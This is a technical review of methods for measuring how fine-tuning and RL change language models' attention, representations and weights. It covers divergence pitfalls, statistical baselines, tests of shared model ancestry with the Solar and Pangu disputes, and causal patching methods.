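Some researchers average the attention of all heads in a layer and then compare the averaged rows, which can hide changes in individual heads. Suppose a layer has two heads, one attending only to token A and the other only to token B, and fine-tuning swaps their roles. Each head's row changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) or the reverse, so its Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is ln 2, the largest possible value. The averaged row is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so its JSD is zero.

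Averaging the rows before computing the divergence can lower the result but never raise it, compared with averaging the divergences between the original rows. This is because JSD and KL are both convex functions of the two rows together.

Fine-tuning is unlikely to make heads swap roles completely, but it may well change just a few heads. If all 32 heads in a layer attend only to token A and one of them switches entirely to token B, that head has a JSD of 0.693. Computing the JSD for each head and then averaging gives 0.022, while averaging the attention rows first and then computing the JSD gives 0.011. Even the first method, which is the better one, makes a complete change in one head look small, so the values for individual heads are worth reporting too.

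*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) measures how much attention heads in Qwen3 models give to an empty "think" block, which is used in the prompt to make the models answer without reasoning first. About 90% of heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention, and only five to seven heads in each model gave it 10% or more. When the researchers swapped single heads between the original and RL-trained models, the heads that carried the most of RL's effect also attended strongly to the block. In the smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, if seven of the 448 heads changed their attention completely and the rest stayed the same, the average JSD over all heads would be only 0.011.

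*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) still averages over heads before calculating JSD between the layers of a single model. An average does not depend on the order of the heads, which is an advantage when comparing two models with no common base, because their heads do not correspond one to one.

### BERT changed its attention in the last layers

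The best-known measurements of this kind predate current chat models. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, studied BERT-large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads each. They fine-tuned it separately on four datasets:

- MNLI and RTE, which both ask whether one sentence follows from another.
- SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
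- MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

They used the formula above to calculate JSD for each head on examples held out from training. For MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC, attention stayed close to the original model's in the lower and middle layers but changed drastically in the last layers.

The representations changed over a wider range of layers. Hao and colleagues measured them with SVCCA, which first reduces each model's activations to their main directions. It then pairs directions from the two models so that their values are as strongly correlated as possible across tokens. The distance is 1 minus the average correlation. This distance grew with depth, which they attributed to changes accumulating across layers.

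One test separates the layers' effects by restoring one layer at a time to its original weights and measuring how far the fine-tuned model's final representation moves. Restoring any of layers 0 to 10 had little effect, while restoring a middle or late layer had more. The result for the lower layers is convincing because a change made there passes through many more layers, where it could grow. However, the test measures movement of the final representation, not loss of accuracy.

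Hao and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning changes attention mainly in the last layers, and representations in both the middle and last layers.

#### How much of the change depends on the task?

Two further comparisons suggest that the change in the last layers is partly due to chance. The first is between two copies of BERT fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. For MNLI and SST-2, the two models' attention was very similar in the lower and middle layers but diverged in the last ones. For MRPC, a much smaller dataset, it diverged as early as the ninth layer. One possible reason for the divergence is that each run adds a new classifier on top of BERT, and the classifier's starting weights depend on the seed.

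In the second, they compared pairs of models trained on different datasets, using 200 examples from each dataset. Layers 0 to 7 remained similar in every pair. In the higher layers, the MNLI and RTE models were the most alike, as expected for two versions of the same task. The models for MRPC and SST-2, which differ in subject and in whether the input is one sentence or two, were the least alike.

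#### Small changes that JSD misses

Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, applied the same JSD formula to English and Russian BERT models trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable. They also turned attention into graphs by linking two tokens wherever the attention weight exceeded a threshold, then compared properties of the graphs, such as the number of links and closed loops. By this graph measure, the English models changed noticeably only in the last four layers, while in the Russian models the change grew steadily from the bottom layer to the top.

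The graphs also showed changes in the first six layers that barely affected JSD. For example, changing a row from (0.92, 0.04, 0.04) to (0.92, 0.06, 0.02) gives a JSD of only 0.003, but increases the number of links above a threshold of 0.05 from one to two. Early layers with a low JSD may therefore still have many small changes among weakly attended tokens.

### Plain text and instructions

Instruction tuning of generative models gave different results. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared Meta's original LLaMA models with Alpaca and Vicuna, which are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 instructions with answers generated by GPT-3, and Vicuna on 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared. The researchers fed science articles to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of each model,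 one sentence of about ten words at a time.

They call their measure Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the printed formula is

½ Σᵢ [KL(Aᵢ‖Bᵢ) + KL(Bᵢ‖Aᵢ)]

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two models' rows for word i. This is the symmetrised KL divergence, summed over the words instead of averaged. If all ten rows of a sentence changed from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8), the result would be 8.3, or 12 times the maximum JSD of a single row. These values can't be compared with those for BERT. Gao and colleagues also averaged the heads first, after dropping the first token and rescaling the rows.

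The researchers used versions 0 and 1.1 of Vicuna 13B as a reference pair to judge whether a divergence was large. These versions share their training data and differ only in how they separate the turns of a conversation and calculate the loss. On plain sentences, Vicuna 13B diverged from its LLaMA base more than the two reference versions diverged from each other, while Vicuna 7B and both Alpaca models diverged less. Adding an instruction before each sentence gave the same result. They conclude that instruction tuning has a limited effect on general attention.

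"Limited" here means no larger than the difference between two versions of Vicuna. Because the heads were averaged first, the result also doesn't show how much individual heads changed. Another test in the same study kept the heads separate and measured how well a layer's heads together could predict readers' eye movements on the same sentences. The best layer of Alpaca 13B scored 55.05% for native English readers, slightly below LLaMA's 55.66%. The changes were small but spread throughout the model, with 20 of its 40 layers differing significantly from LLaMA's and 16 of those scoring lower.

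#### More sensitivity to instructions in deeper layers

Gao and colleagues then put a request to translate or paraphrase before each sentence and measured how much each model's attention among the sentence's own words changed. Attention changed in all the models, especially in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the change shrank in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna.

Alpaca and Vicuna responded no more strongly than LLaMA to a prefix of five random English words in most layers, so their extra sensitivity is not just a reaction to any added text. But a list of random words isn't a close match for an instruction. An ordinary sentence that asks for nothing would be a better control, because it would show whether the deeper layers respond to the request itself or to any well-formed text.

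*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports a similar result for activations. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B had similar activations at matching depths on web text, but their later layers differed much more on prompts that test instruction following. In both studies, testing only on plain text would have missed much of what instruction tuning changed.

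### Does the late-layer pattern hold in recent models?

Since 2025, researchers have found the largest changes in attention in middle layers, in late layers and at depths that vary with the task, so the late-layer pattern does not hold generally. They have also used many different measures, which makes it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from differences between the models.

#### Supervised fine-tuning

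Tahmasbi, Majidi and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *From Building Blocks to Planning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12,000 examples of moving, rotating and resizing shapes drawn in text characters. They computed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' head-averaged attention from the answer to the prompt. The divergence was highest in layers 16 and 20 of the 28 layers (numbered from 0) and much smaller in the first and last.

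The formula averages the heads' raw scores before the softmax. The result can differ a lot from an average of attention rows, because a head with large scores dominates. If one head has scores of (6, 0) and another has (0, 2), averaging their attention rows gives the first token 56% of the attention, but a softmax of their averaged scores gives it 88%. The notation also suggests that each model read its own answer. If so, differences between the answers could account for some of the divergence.

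Tahmasbi and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model gave more attention to the system prompt (the general instructions at the start) than to the drawings, and that the prompt's greater length did not fully explain the difference. An attention sink could be responsible, since the first token belongs to the system prompt. They report that the earliest layers divided their attention more evenly, which fits this explanation because sinks typically form only after the first few layers.

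Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fully fine-tuning four models for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They computed KL for each head before averaging. Attention changed most in different layers depending on the model and the task, and those layers often weren't the ones that mattered most for performance. Representations, by contrast, changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers in every case.

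The average KL was about 7 to 10 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0 to 1 in Llama 2 7B. Li, Sen and colleagues attribute this difference to size, arguing that larger models already have more features they can reuse. However, the models also come from different generations, so the comparison does not isolate size. A KL of 7 is very large. If a base head put all its attention on one token, it would mean that the fine-tuned head gave that token less than 0.1%. Either attention in the small model changed almost completely, or a minority of rows with probabilities close to zero dominated the average. JSD would help to decide between these explanations, because no row could contribute more than 0.693.

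Attention to a particular kind of token can rise in some layers and fall in others. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) looked at a model trained with low-rank adapters to match documents with search queries. Attention between matching words generally fell from layer 11 onwards but rose in the last layer. Attention to rare terms rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 onwards. Heads within the same layer varied widely. JSD would not distinguish the rises from the falls, because it is positive for any change.

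Changes in attention also depend on the amount of training. *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering* (2025) tracked the last token's attention in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, using the sentence "a man is driving a car". After about 100 steps of LoRA training, attention had moved from the surrounding prompt to "man", "driving" and "car". After much longer training, it became more uniform again. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed the intermediate stage.

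Even within one pair of models, the layer where attention starts to differ can depend on the measure. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) compared IBM's Granite-4.1-3B Instruct with a version trained further to focus on one instruction and ignore distracting ones. The share of attention on the target instruction was the same in both models through layer 20 and differed sharply from layer 22. But the share on the distracting instructions differed from layer 7 onward, at 5% to 25% in the further-trained model and 20% to 50% in the Instruct model.

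#### Reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that attention changes in the later layers after RL comes from models that read both images and text. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined three families of these models, each with published versions from before and after RL. In all three, the tokens of the written reasoning attended more to the image after RL in the middle-to-late layers, but not in the early ones. The weights changed most in the middle layers.

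This measure sums attention over the whole image, so it would not detect a shift from one part of the image to another. It also tracks attention while each model generates its own reasoning, and RL can change the length and content of that reasoning.

*Look at Where You Think* (2026) used fixed text and found that ordinary RL hardly changed the attention of the heads studied. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B so that certain heads would attend to the part of the image that contains the evidence. They then measured these heads' preference for the evidence over another region, on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference was 0.844 before RL and 0.842 after RL that rewarded only correct answers. It rose to 0.895 after RL with an added attention term in the training objective.

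The two results are compatible. RL could increase attention to the image as a whole without shifting the attention of particular heads to a better part of it. Also, the heads in the second study had already learned to find the evidence, which left less room for improvement.

Indirect evidence from text-only models also varies with the starting model. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared the circuits that models used for mathematics problems before and after training, and counted the attention heads that were new to the circuit. SFT added many heads, mostly in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but in the early and middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B. RL with GRPO added fewer, and the set of added heads kept changing during training. These counts do not measure changes in attention rows, because a head can join a circuit without changing where it attends, for instance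 when later layers start to use its output.

The difference from BERT may come partly from the kind of training. Fine-tuning switched the BERT models from predicting missing words to classifying sentences through a new output layer, which pushes the layers just below it to change the most. A generative model still predicts the next token after fine-tuning and keeps its old output layer, so attention in its last layers may not have to change as much. A direct test would fine-tune the same generative model once with a new classifier and once to write the answer as text.

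### What a changed row cannot show

An attention row shows where a head reads from, but the head's effect also depends on the values it reads. If aⱼ and vⱼ are the base head's attention to token j and that token's value vector, and a′ⱼ and v′ⱼ are the fine-tuned ones, the change in the head's weighted average of values is

Σⱼ (a′ⱼ − aⱼ) vⱼ + Σⱼ a′ⱼ (v′ⱼ − vⱼ).

The first sum is the effect of moving attention, and the second is the effect of changing the values. JSD measures neither.

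A head's output can change even when its attention does not. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), so its output is their average, (0.5, 0.5). If fine-tuning doubles both values, the average becomes (1, 1), but the attention row stays the same, so its JSD is zero. Attention can also change without affecting the output. If both tokens have the value (1, 1), the head produces (1, 1) however it divides its attention, so a change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8) has no effect on the output, although the JSD is 0.193. Fine-tuning can also change the output matrix W_O or the MLP, neither of which affects that layer's attention rows.

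This may be what happened in BERT's middle layers, where attention barely changed but restoring the original weights still affected the final representation. That effect probably came from changes in the values, the output matrices or the MLPs, although small changes in attention could also have contributed.

A changed row also does not show that fine-tuning changed that head's weights. Queries and keys are computed from the residual stream, so a head with its original weights will attend differently if earlier layers have altered its input. For example, if two tokens have equal scores, the row is (0.5, 0.5). If changes in earlier layers raise the first score by 2, the row becomes (0.88, 0.12) and the JSD is 0.09, although W_Q and W_K are the same in both models.

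The remedy is the one used for whole layers: give both versions of the head the same input. This requires a third attention row, R, from the base head when it reads the fine-tuned model's residual stream. Comparing P with R measures the inherited change, and comparing R with Q measures the effect of the head's own new weights. The two divergences do not add up to the total, but their square roots set a limit on it:

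√JSD(P, Q) ≤ √JSD(P, R) + √JSD(R, Q)

If JSD(R, Q) is close to zero, nearly all the change in that head came from earlier layers. The BERT and LLaMA studies compared only P with Q, so some of the change they found in the last layers may have come from earlier layers.

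## When is a difference large, and when does similarity show common origin?

An average attention divergence (JSD) of 0.05 is small for a head without an attention sink, but close to the maximum of 0.069 for a head that puts 90% of its attention on a sink in both models. The meaning of a cosine similarity also depends on what is being compared. A cosine of 0.98 between two weight matrices implies a relative weight change of about 20%, far above the 0.1% to 0.5% change in typical RL runs for mathematics. The same cosine between two vectors of normalisation weights can be lower than the value expected for unrelated models.

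### Four yardsticks

A measured difference is easier to interpret when compared with that of a reference pair, two models whose difference we already understand. The comparison requires the same prompts, tokens and averaging method for both pairs.

| Reference pair | What a larger difference suggests |
|---|---|
| A model and its copy at lower precision | The change exceeds the effect of rounding |
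| Two runs of the same fine-tuning with different seeds | The change exceeds the chance variation between runs |
| The base model and a version fine-tuned equally long on neutral data | The change depends on what the data contained |
| Two unrelated models | The fine-tuned model has little left in common with its base |

Rounding a model's weights can change them more than many RL updates do. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing the ancestry of published models, reports a cosine of 0.998 between the weights of Mistral 7B and a 4-bit copy. That corresponds to a relative weight change of about 6%, more than ten times that of many RL updates. RL can still change the model's answers more on the tasks it trained for, because its small changes all serve one objective, unlike rounding errors.

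Comparing runs with different random seeds, as researchers have done for BERT, can show how much of a fine-tune's change is repeatable. Suppose two runs each end at a distance of 10 from the base model. If their movements have nothing in common, they are at right angles, and the two fine-tuned models are 10√2 ≈ 14.1 apart. If the two models are only 10 apart, half of each run's squared movement is shared. So a fine-tune can contain a large, repeatable change even when it is no closer to the other run than to the base model. The two versions of Vicuna used earlier as a reference pair give a rougher comparison, because they also differ in how they were trained.

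Neutral data should match the real training data in format and length but leave out the content under study. For a model fine-tuned on medical conversations, the neutral data could be conversations on various other subjects. If fine-tuning on neutral data moves the activations by 8% and fine-tuning on medical data moves them by 10%, we can't conclude that the medical content moved them by 2%, because the two movements may point in different directions. Comparing the two fine-tuned models directly avoids this mistake.

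### A scale for differences in output

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured the KL divergence between many kinds of model pair on one scale. They computed the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large text collection. They estimated the KL divergence as half the variance, across texts, of the difference between two models' log-probabilities. If the differences for four texts are 1, 3, 1 and 3 nats, the variance is 1 and the estimate is 0.5 nats per text. Dividing the estimate by the average text length, 972 bytes, and converting nats to bits gives bits per byte.

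| Pair of models | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in pretraining | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Pythia 410M pretrained with different seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Base and fine-tuned model (66 pairs) | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Original and 8-bit copy | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Original and 4-bit copy | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| Random pair of the same model type | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| Random pair across all types | 2.2 | 5.3 |

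A typical fine-tuned model is therefore closer to its base than to a random model of the same type, and much closer to its base than to a random model of any type. At 0.40 bits per byte, the difference in log-probability varies from text to text with a standard deviation of about 23 nats. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues estimate that the texts contain about 0.71 bits of information per byte.

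The medians are more useful for ranking kinds of difference than for judging a single pair. Among the fine-tuned pairs, the mean is almost four times the median, so a few models moved very far. The formula is an approximation that works best for similar models, and it ignores any change that shifts the log-probability of every text by the same amount. A fine-tune that mainly affects chat could score low on these texts, and the researchers did not test how the values change with subject matter.

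The figures for 8-bit copies are surprisingly high, slightly above the fine-tuning median, although the two groups contain different models. Reducing precision also shifted related models in nearly the same direction. Among eight Llama 2 models, the average cosine between the shifts was 0.98, compared with 0.67 for models drawn at random. Kishino and colleagues interpret this as a structured effect of lower precision. A shift this uniform could also arise if the original and 8-bit models ran under slightly different settings, which would inflate the 8-bit figures and make them a less reliable yardstick.

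### Why CKA needs many prompts

CKA can be close to 1 for unrelated activations. With only two prompts, it is exactly 1 as long as each model's vectors for the two prompts differ. If a model's vectors are a and b, subtracting their average leaves (a − b)/2 and (b − a)/2. The matrix K of dot products is then a positive multiple of the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The other model's matrix K′ is also a positive multiple of this matrix, so the cosine between K and K′ is 1.

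With more prompts the effect weakens, but slowly. Suppose both models' activations are independent random noise with d coordinates. The diagonal entries of K, where each prompt's vector meets itself, are about d. The other entries are typically only about √d in size. When d is much larger than the number of prompts n, the diagonal dominates both K and K′, and the two matrices look alike. For random noise,

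CKA ≈ d/(d + n).

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the participation ratio, calculated here from each direction's share of the variance, replaces d. The table gives the CKA expected by chance when both models have the same participation ratio.

| Prompts | 4,096 equally strong directions | Participation ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
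| 4,096 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |

The OLMo 2 comparison described earlier used up to 1,000 texts per benchmark, so the chance level for its 7-billion-parameter model could be almost any value up to about 0.80, depending on how the activations are spread out.

One correction removes the diagonal. Let A and A′ hold the two models' dot products before centring, with zeros on the diagonal. A debiased estimate of their agreement is

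H(A, A′) = [Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼA′ᵢⱼ + SS′/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) Σᵢ rᵢr′ᵢ] / (n(n − 3))

where rᵢ is the sum of row i of A, S is the sum of all its entries, and r′ᵢ and S′ are the same for A′. The last two terms in the bracket do the work of centring. Debiased CKA is H(A, A′)/√(H(A, A)H(A′, A′)). It needs at least four prompts, averages about zero for unrelated noise, and can come out slightly negative. The rows should come from separate prompts, because tokens from one text resemble each other in both models and would bring some of the bias back.

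The other correction is to shuffle the pairing. Researchers match each prompt's vector in one model with a random prompt's vector in the other, recompute ordinary CKA, and repeat many times. If the true pairing gives 0.98 and the shuffled pairings average 0.976, the apparent agreement is nearly all chance. This method needs no correction formula and also works for RSA and SVCCA. But a CKA well above the shuffled values only shows that both models respond to the prompts in related ways, which two separately trained language models usually do.

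### Confidence intervals over prompts

Even an unbiased measure would give a different value on another set of prompts. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean, where the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-prompt averages divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If the divergence averages 0.050 over 100 prompts with a standard deviation of 0.04, the standard error is 0.004 and the interval runs from about 0.042 to 0.058.

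Treating every token as a separate observation would make the interval too narrow, because tokens in one prompt tend to shift together. With 256 tokens per prompt, the interval could be up to 16 times too narrow.

When comparing a fine-tune with a reference pair, it is better to take the difference on each prompt. For example, if the fine-tune averages 0.050 and the reference pair 0.045, each with a standard error of 0.004, their intervals overlap. But if the two values rise and fall together across prompts, the differences might have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The interval for the average difference would then be about 0.003 to 0.007, which excludes zero.

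A confidence interval for CKA has to come from repeated samples, because CKA is not an average over prompts. The standard bootstrap draws these samples with replacement, so the same prompt can appear more than once in a sample. The products between copies behave like the diagonal entries and raise the value again. Drawing smaller samples without replacement avoids this, but the spread then has to be adjusted for sample size.

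With nearly 10,000 texts, sampling error becomes small. Kishino and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0024 for an average divergence of 0.11 between Pythia seeds, and the values from a second random set of texts had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the first. But the standard error accounts only for the choice of texts from one collection. Running more prompts through the same two models won't show whether fine-tuning with another seed would give a different result.

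### Testing for a shared random start

Similar outputs are weak evidence that two models have a common ancestor. In the table of divergences, two Pythia models with separate random starts are closer to each other than a typical base model is to its fine-tune. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found the same problem with the Jensen-Shannon divergence of next-token distributions. CodeLlama 7B, which Meta trained from Llama 2 7B, diverged more from Llama 2 7B than the original Llama 7B did from Amber, a model with a separate origin.

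Their test instead uses the weights to check whether two models began from independent random weights. It counts them as independent even if they learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. The test relies on the fact that random initialisation and the usual optimisers treat all hidden units in a layer alike, so every ordering of the units is equally likely. Unit 57 in one model will usually resemble unit 57 in the other if both were fine-tuned from a common base, but there is no reason for it to do so if the models are independent.

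1. Measure the similarity of the two models' weights.
2. Reorder the hidden units of one model at random, without changing what it computes, and measure again.
3. Repeat this T times.
4. Calculate p = (1 + number of reordered copies at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1).

With 99 reorderings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The test can use raw distances that are unreliable on their own because the reordered copies, which have exactly the same weights, provide a baseline for comparison.

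Repeating the measurement millions of times would be slow, so Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible, then compute the rank correlation between the paired positions. For independent models every pairing is equally likely, so they can calculate the p-value directly from statistical theory. With ten units, the chance of a perfect match in order is 1 in 3,628,800. Fisher's method combines the layers' p-values by comparing −2Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per layer. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined value of about 0.017.

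The researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For each of the 69 related pairs, the shortcut gave a p-value too small to represent as a 64-bit number. One of these models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through 750 billion more tokens of training. To check for false positives, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random initializations. After 18 billion tokens, the test on the weights gave a p-value of 0.82.

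A p-value of 0.01 means that independent models would give a result at least this extreme 1% of the time. It is not the probability that the models are independent, and it doesn't measure how much of one model derives from the other. It also can't show which model came first or whether both descend from a third. Testing many pairs adds false alarms, and a threshold of 0.05 would produce about seven among the 141 independent pairs here.

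A large p-value does not prove independence, because anyone who copies a model can reorder its hidden units and defeat the basic test. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues developed a second version that pairs the units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations. Reordering the units of a gated MLP without changing its output moves both sets of activations in the same way, so the two pairings agree if the models are related. This version has no exact guarantee, but its results for the 141 independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. It also works between models of different sizes, and they used it to identify which layers Meta had kept from Llama 3.1 8B when making Llama 3.2 3B.

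Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, test the embedding tables instead, using the tokens that both vocabularies contain. They find the rotation U that best aligns the two tables and the reordering P of coordinates closest to it. Their p-value is

d! · exp(−t²/2)

where d is the number of coordinates and t, the sum of the diagonal entries of PUᵀ, equals d for a perfect match. The factor d! allows for the number of reorderings that could have matched by luck. For 4,096 coordinates, the expression falls below 1 once t exceeds about 245, or 6% of the maximum, and then shrinks extremely fast.

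### The cosine trap and the Solar dispute

Normalisation weights are an especially poor basis for claims about ancestry. They usually start at 1 and often stay positive, so two vectors of them point in similar directions whatever their origin. If both sets of entries average 1 with an independent spread (standard deviation) of 0.1, the expected cosine is about

1² / (1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99.

Two vectors can have a high cosine just because their entries share a nonzero average. The cosine of (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) is 4/4.04 ≈ 0.99, but once we subtract the average of 1 from each entry, the products cancel and the correlation is 0. This has little effect on ordinary weight matrices because their entries average about zero. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine of only 0.003 between the 4-bit Mistral copy and an unrelated model of the same shape.

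In a public dispute on 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that the Korean developer Upstage might have fine-tuned a Chinese model instead of building its own, KoreaTechDesk reports. He had compared Upstage's Solar Open 100B with GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and found a cosine similarity of 96.8% between their normalisation weights. A Korean programme for independently developed models was shortly due to hold its first evaluation and eliminate one of five teams, according to Digital Today.

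Upstage held a verification meeting in Seoul. It also explained that its published code for running Solar reused parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase, which the licence allowed, and said it had corrected the attribution.

Unrelated vectors would reach a cosine of 96.8% if their spread were about 18% of their mean, so the cosine alone cannot settle whether one model was copied from another. Sionic AI's own analysis, *solar vs glm*, concludes that normalisation weights alone are insufficient to decide whether one model derives from another. It gives a correlation of about 1.0 for INTELLECT, which is known to derive from GLM, and about 0.02 for the independent model Phi. This removes the original evidence for copying but does not establish how Upstage trained Solar.

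### The Pangu dispute

An earlier dispute had stronger, though still indirect, evidence. On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. Upcycling builds such a model from the weights of an ordinary one and then continues training.

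Because the two architectures differ, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the claim, compares summary statistics instead of individual weights. It computes the standard deviation of the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer, which gives one curve across the layers for each kind of matrix. The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, with an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The curves were also very similar for Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen 1.8B, a documented case of upcycling the second model into the first.

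The 0.927 is more informative than the Solar cosine because it can be compared with a background range. Zhang and Goldstein also compared several lineage tests on LeaFBench, an existing benchmark, where this method gave a related pair a higher score than an unrelated one with probability 0.995. But each curve has only one value per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the curves contain less independent evidence than their length suggests.

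The training recipe may influence the curves too. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, correlated the Frobenius norms of matrices across layers. For matrices of the same shape whose entries average zero, this is equivalent to correlating their standard deviations. Models of different sizes from the same series, which shared a training pipeline but not necessarily any weights, scored higher than models from unrelated developers. When Chen and colleagues applied HonestAGI's version of the measure, the two groups' scores overlapped. A high correlation could therefore reflect similar training methods as well as inherited weights.

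Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab rejected the claim the next day, stating that it had not built Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported that the accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that the project had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Reused code can explain the notice, but it is little evidence of where the weights came from.

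Bin Adil and Aamir write that HonestAGI's repository was later taken down and that no neutral party could rerun the analysis. Pairing hidden units or aligning embeddings would test the claim more directly than the correlation between curves, because these methods check for inherited structure that a similar training recipe probably would not reproduce.

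## Do the parts that change most produce the new behaviour?

Finding which parts of a model produce a new behaviour requires a causal test, which restores, removes or transplants part of a model and measures the effect on behaviour. A plot of changes by layer usually has a peak, but the peak cannot establish where the model stores what it learned. Attention might change most in layer 20, for instance, without layer 20 being responsible for the new behaviour.

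### Why a large change can have a small effect

Let L be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the best wrong one. If fine-tuning changes one layer's output by a vector Δ, the effect on L is, to first order,

⟨g, Δ⟩ = ‖g‖ ‖Δ‖ cos θ

where the gradient g lists how strongly L responds to a small change in each coordinate, and θ is the angle between g and Δ. Relative weight change and representation drift measure only the size of a change, ‖Δ‖.

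Suppose fine-tuning changes one layer's output by a vector of length 10 and another's by a vector of length 1, and g has length 1 at both layers. In 4,096 dimensions, a change in a direction unrelated to g typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with it. The larger change would therefore move L by only about 0.16 if its direction were unrelated to g, while the smaller change would move L by 1 if it pointed exactly along g.

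Real changes fall between these extremes. Training moves the weights in directions that reduce its loss, so larger changes may well tend to matter more. But training also has side effects that increase ‖Δ‖ without contributing to the new behaviour.

### How to test one part of a model

In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one run and insert it into another at the same layer and token. The runs can use one model with two prompts, or two models with the same prompt. If inserting an activation from the fine-tuned model gives the base model the new behaviour, that activation is sufficient for the behaviour. If inserting the base model's activation into the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour, the activation it replaced was necessary.

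A patched residual stream carries everything that earlier layers added to it. If patching the stream after layer 20 transfers a behaviour, the weights responsible could be in any layer up to that point.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of many patches at once. An edge links the output of one component, such as an attention head or an MLP, to the input of a later one. Because blocks only add to the residual stream, each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, and researchers can replace a single term in that sum. Testing every edge separately would be slow, since a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has over half a million of them. EAP instead gives each edge the score

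|average over prompts of ⟨g, Δa⟩|

where Δa is the change in the later component's input when the earlier component's output comes from a corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of L with respect to that input.

This straight-line estimate can miss an important edge. Suppose L rises one-for-one with an input until the input reaches 1, then stays flat. If the input is 5 on the intact prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers L by 1. But the gradient at 5 is zero, so the edge's score is also zero.

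Partial application of ΔW tests weights instead of activations. Researchers choose a set S of matrices and build the model

W₀ + t ΔW_S

where ΔW_S is the part of the weight delta in those matrices and t is the fraction to add. They can also start from the fine-tuned model and remove ΔW_S. The two tests can disagree. If either of two layers can produce a behaviour alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the behaviour requires both layers, each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

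### Are the changed layers also the important ones?

In the study by Li and colleagues described earlier, attention changed most in different layers depending on the model and task. The researchers also compared each layer's attention change, measured by KL divergence, with its importance for the task. The study covered four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and three tasks with two datasets each.

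To find the important components, the researchers applied EAP to the fine-tuned models, using corrupted prompts that hid the information each task requires: the words that express sentiment, the answer within a passage, or the whole English sentence to translate. They kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

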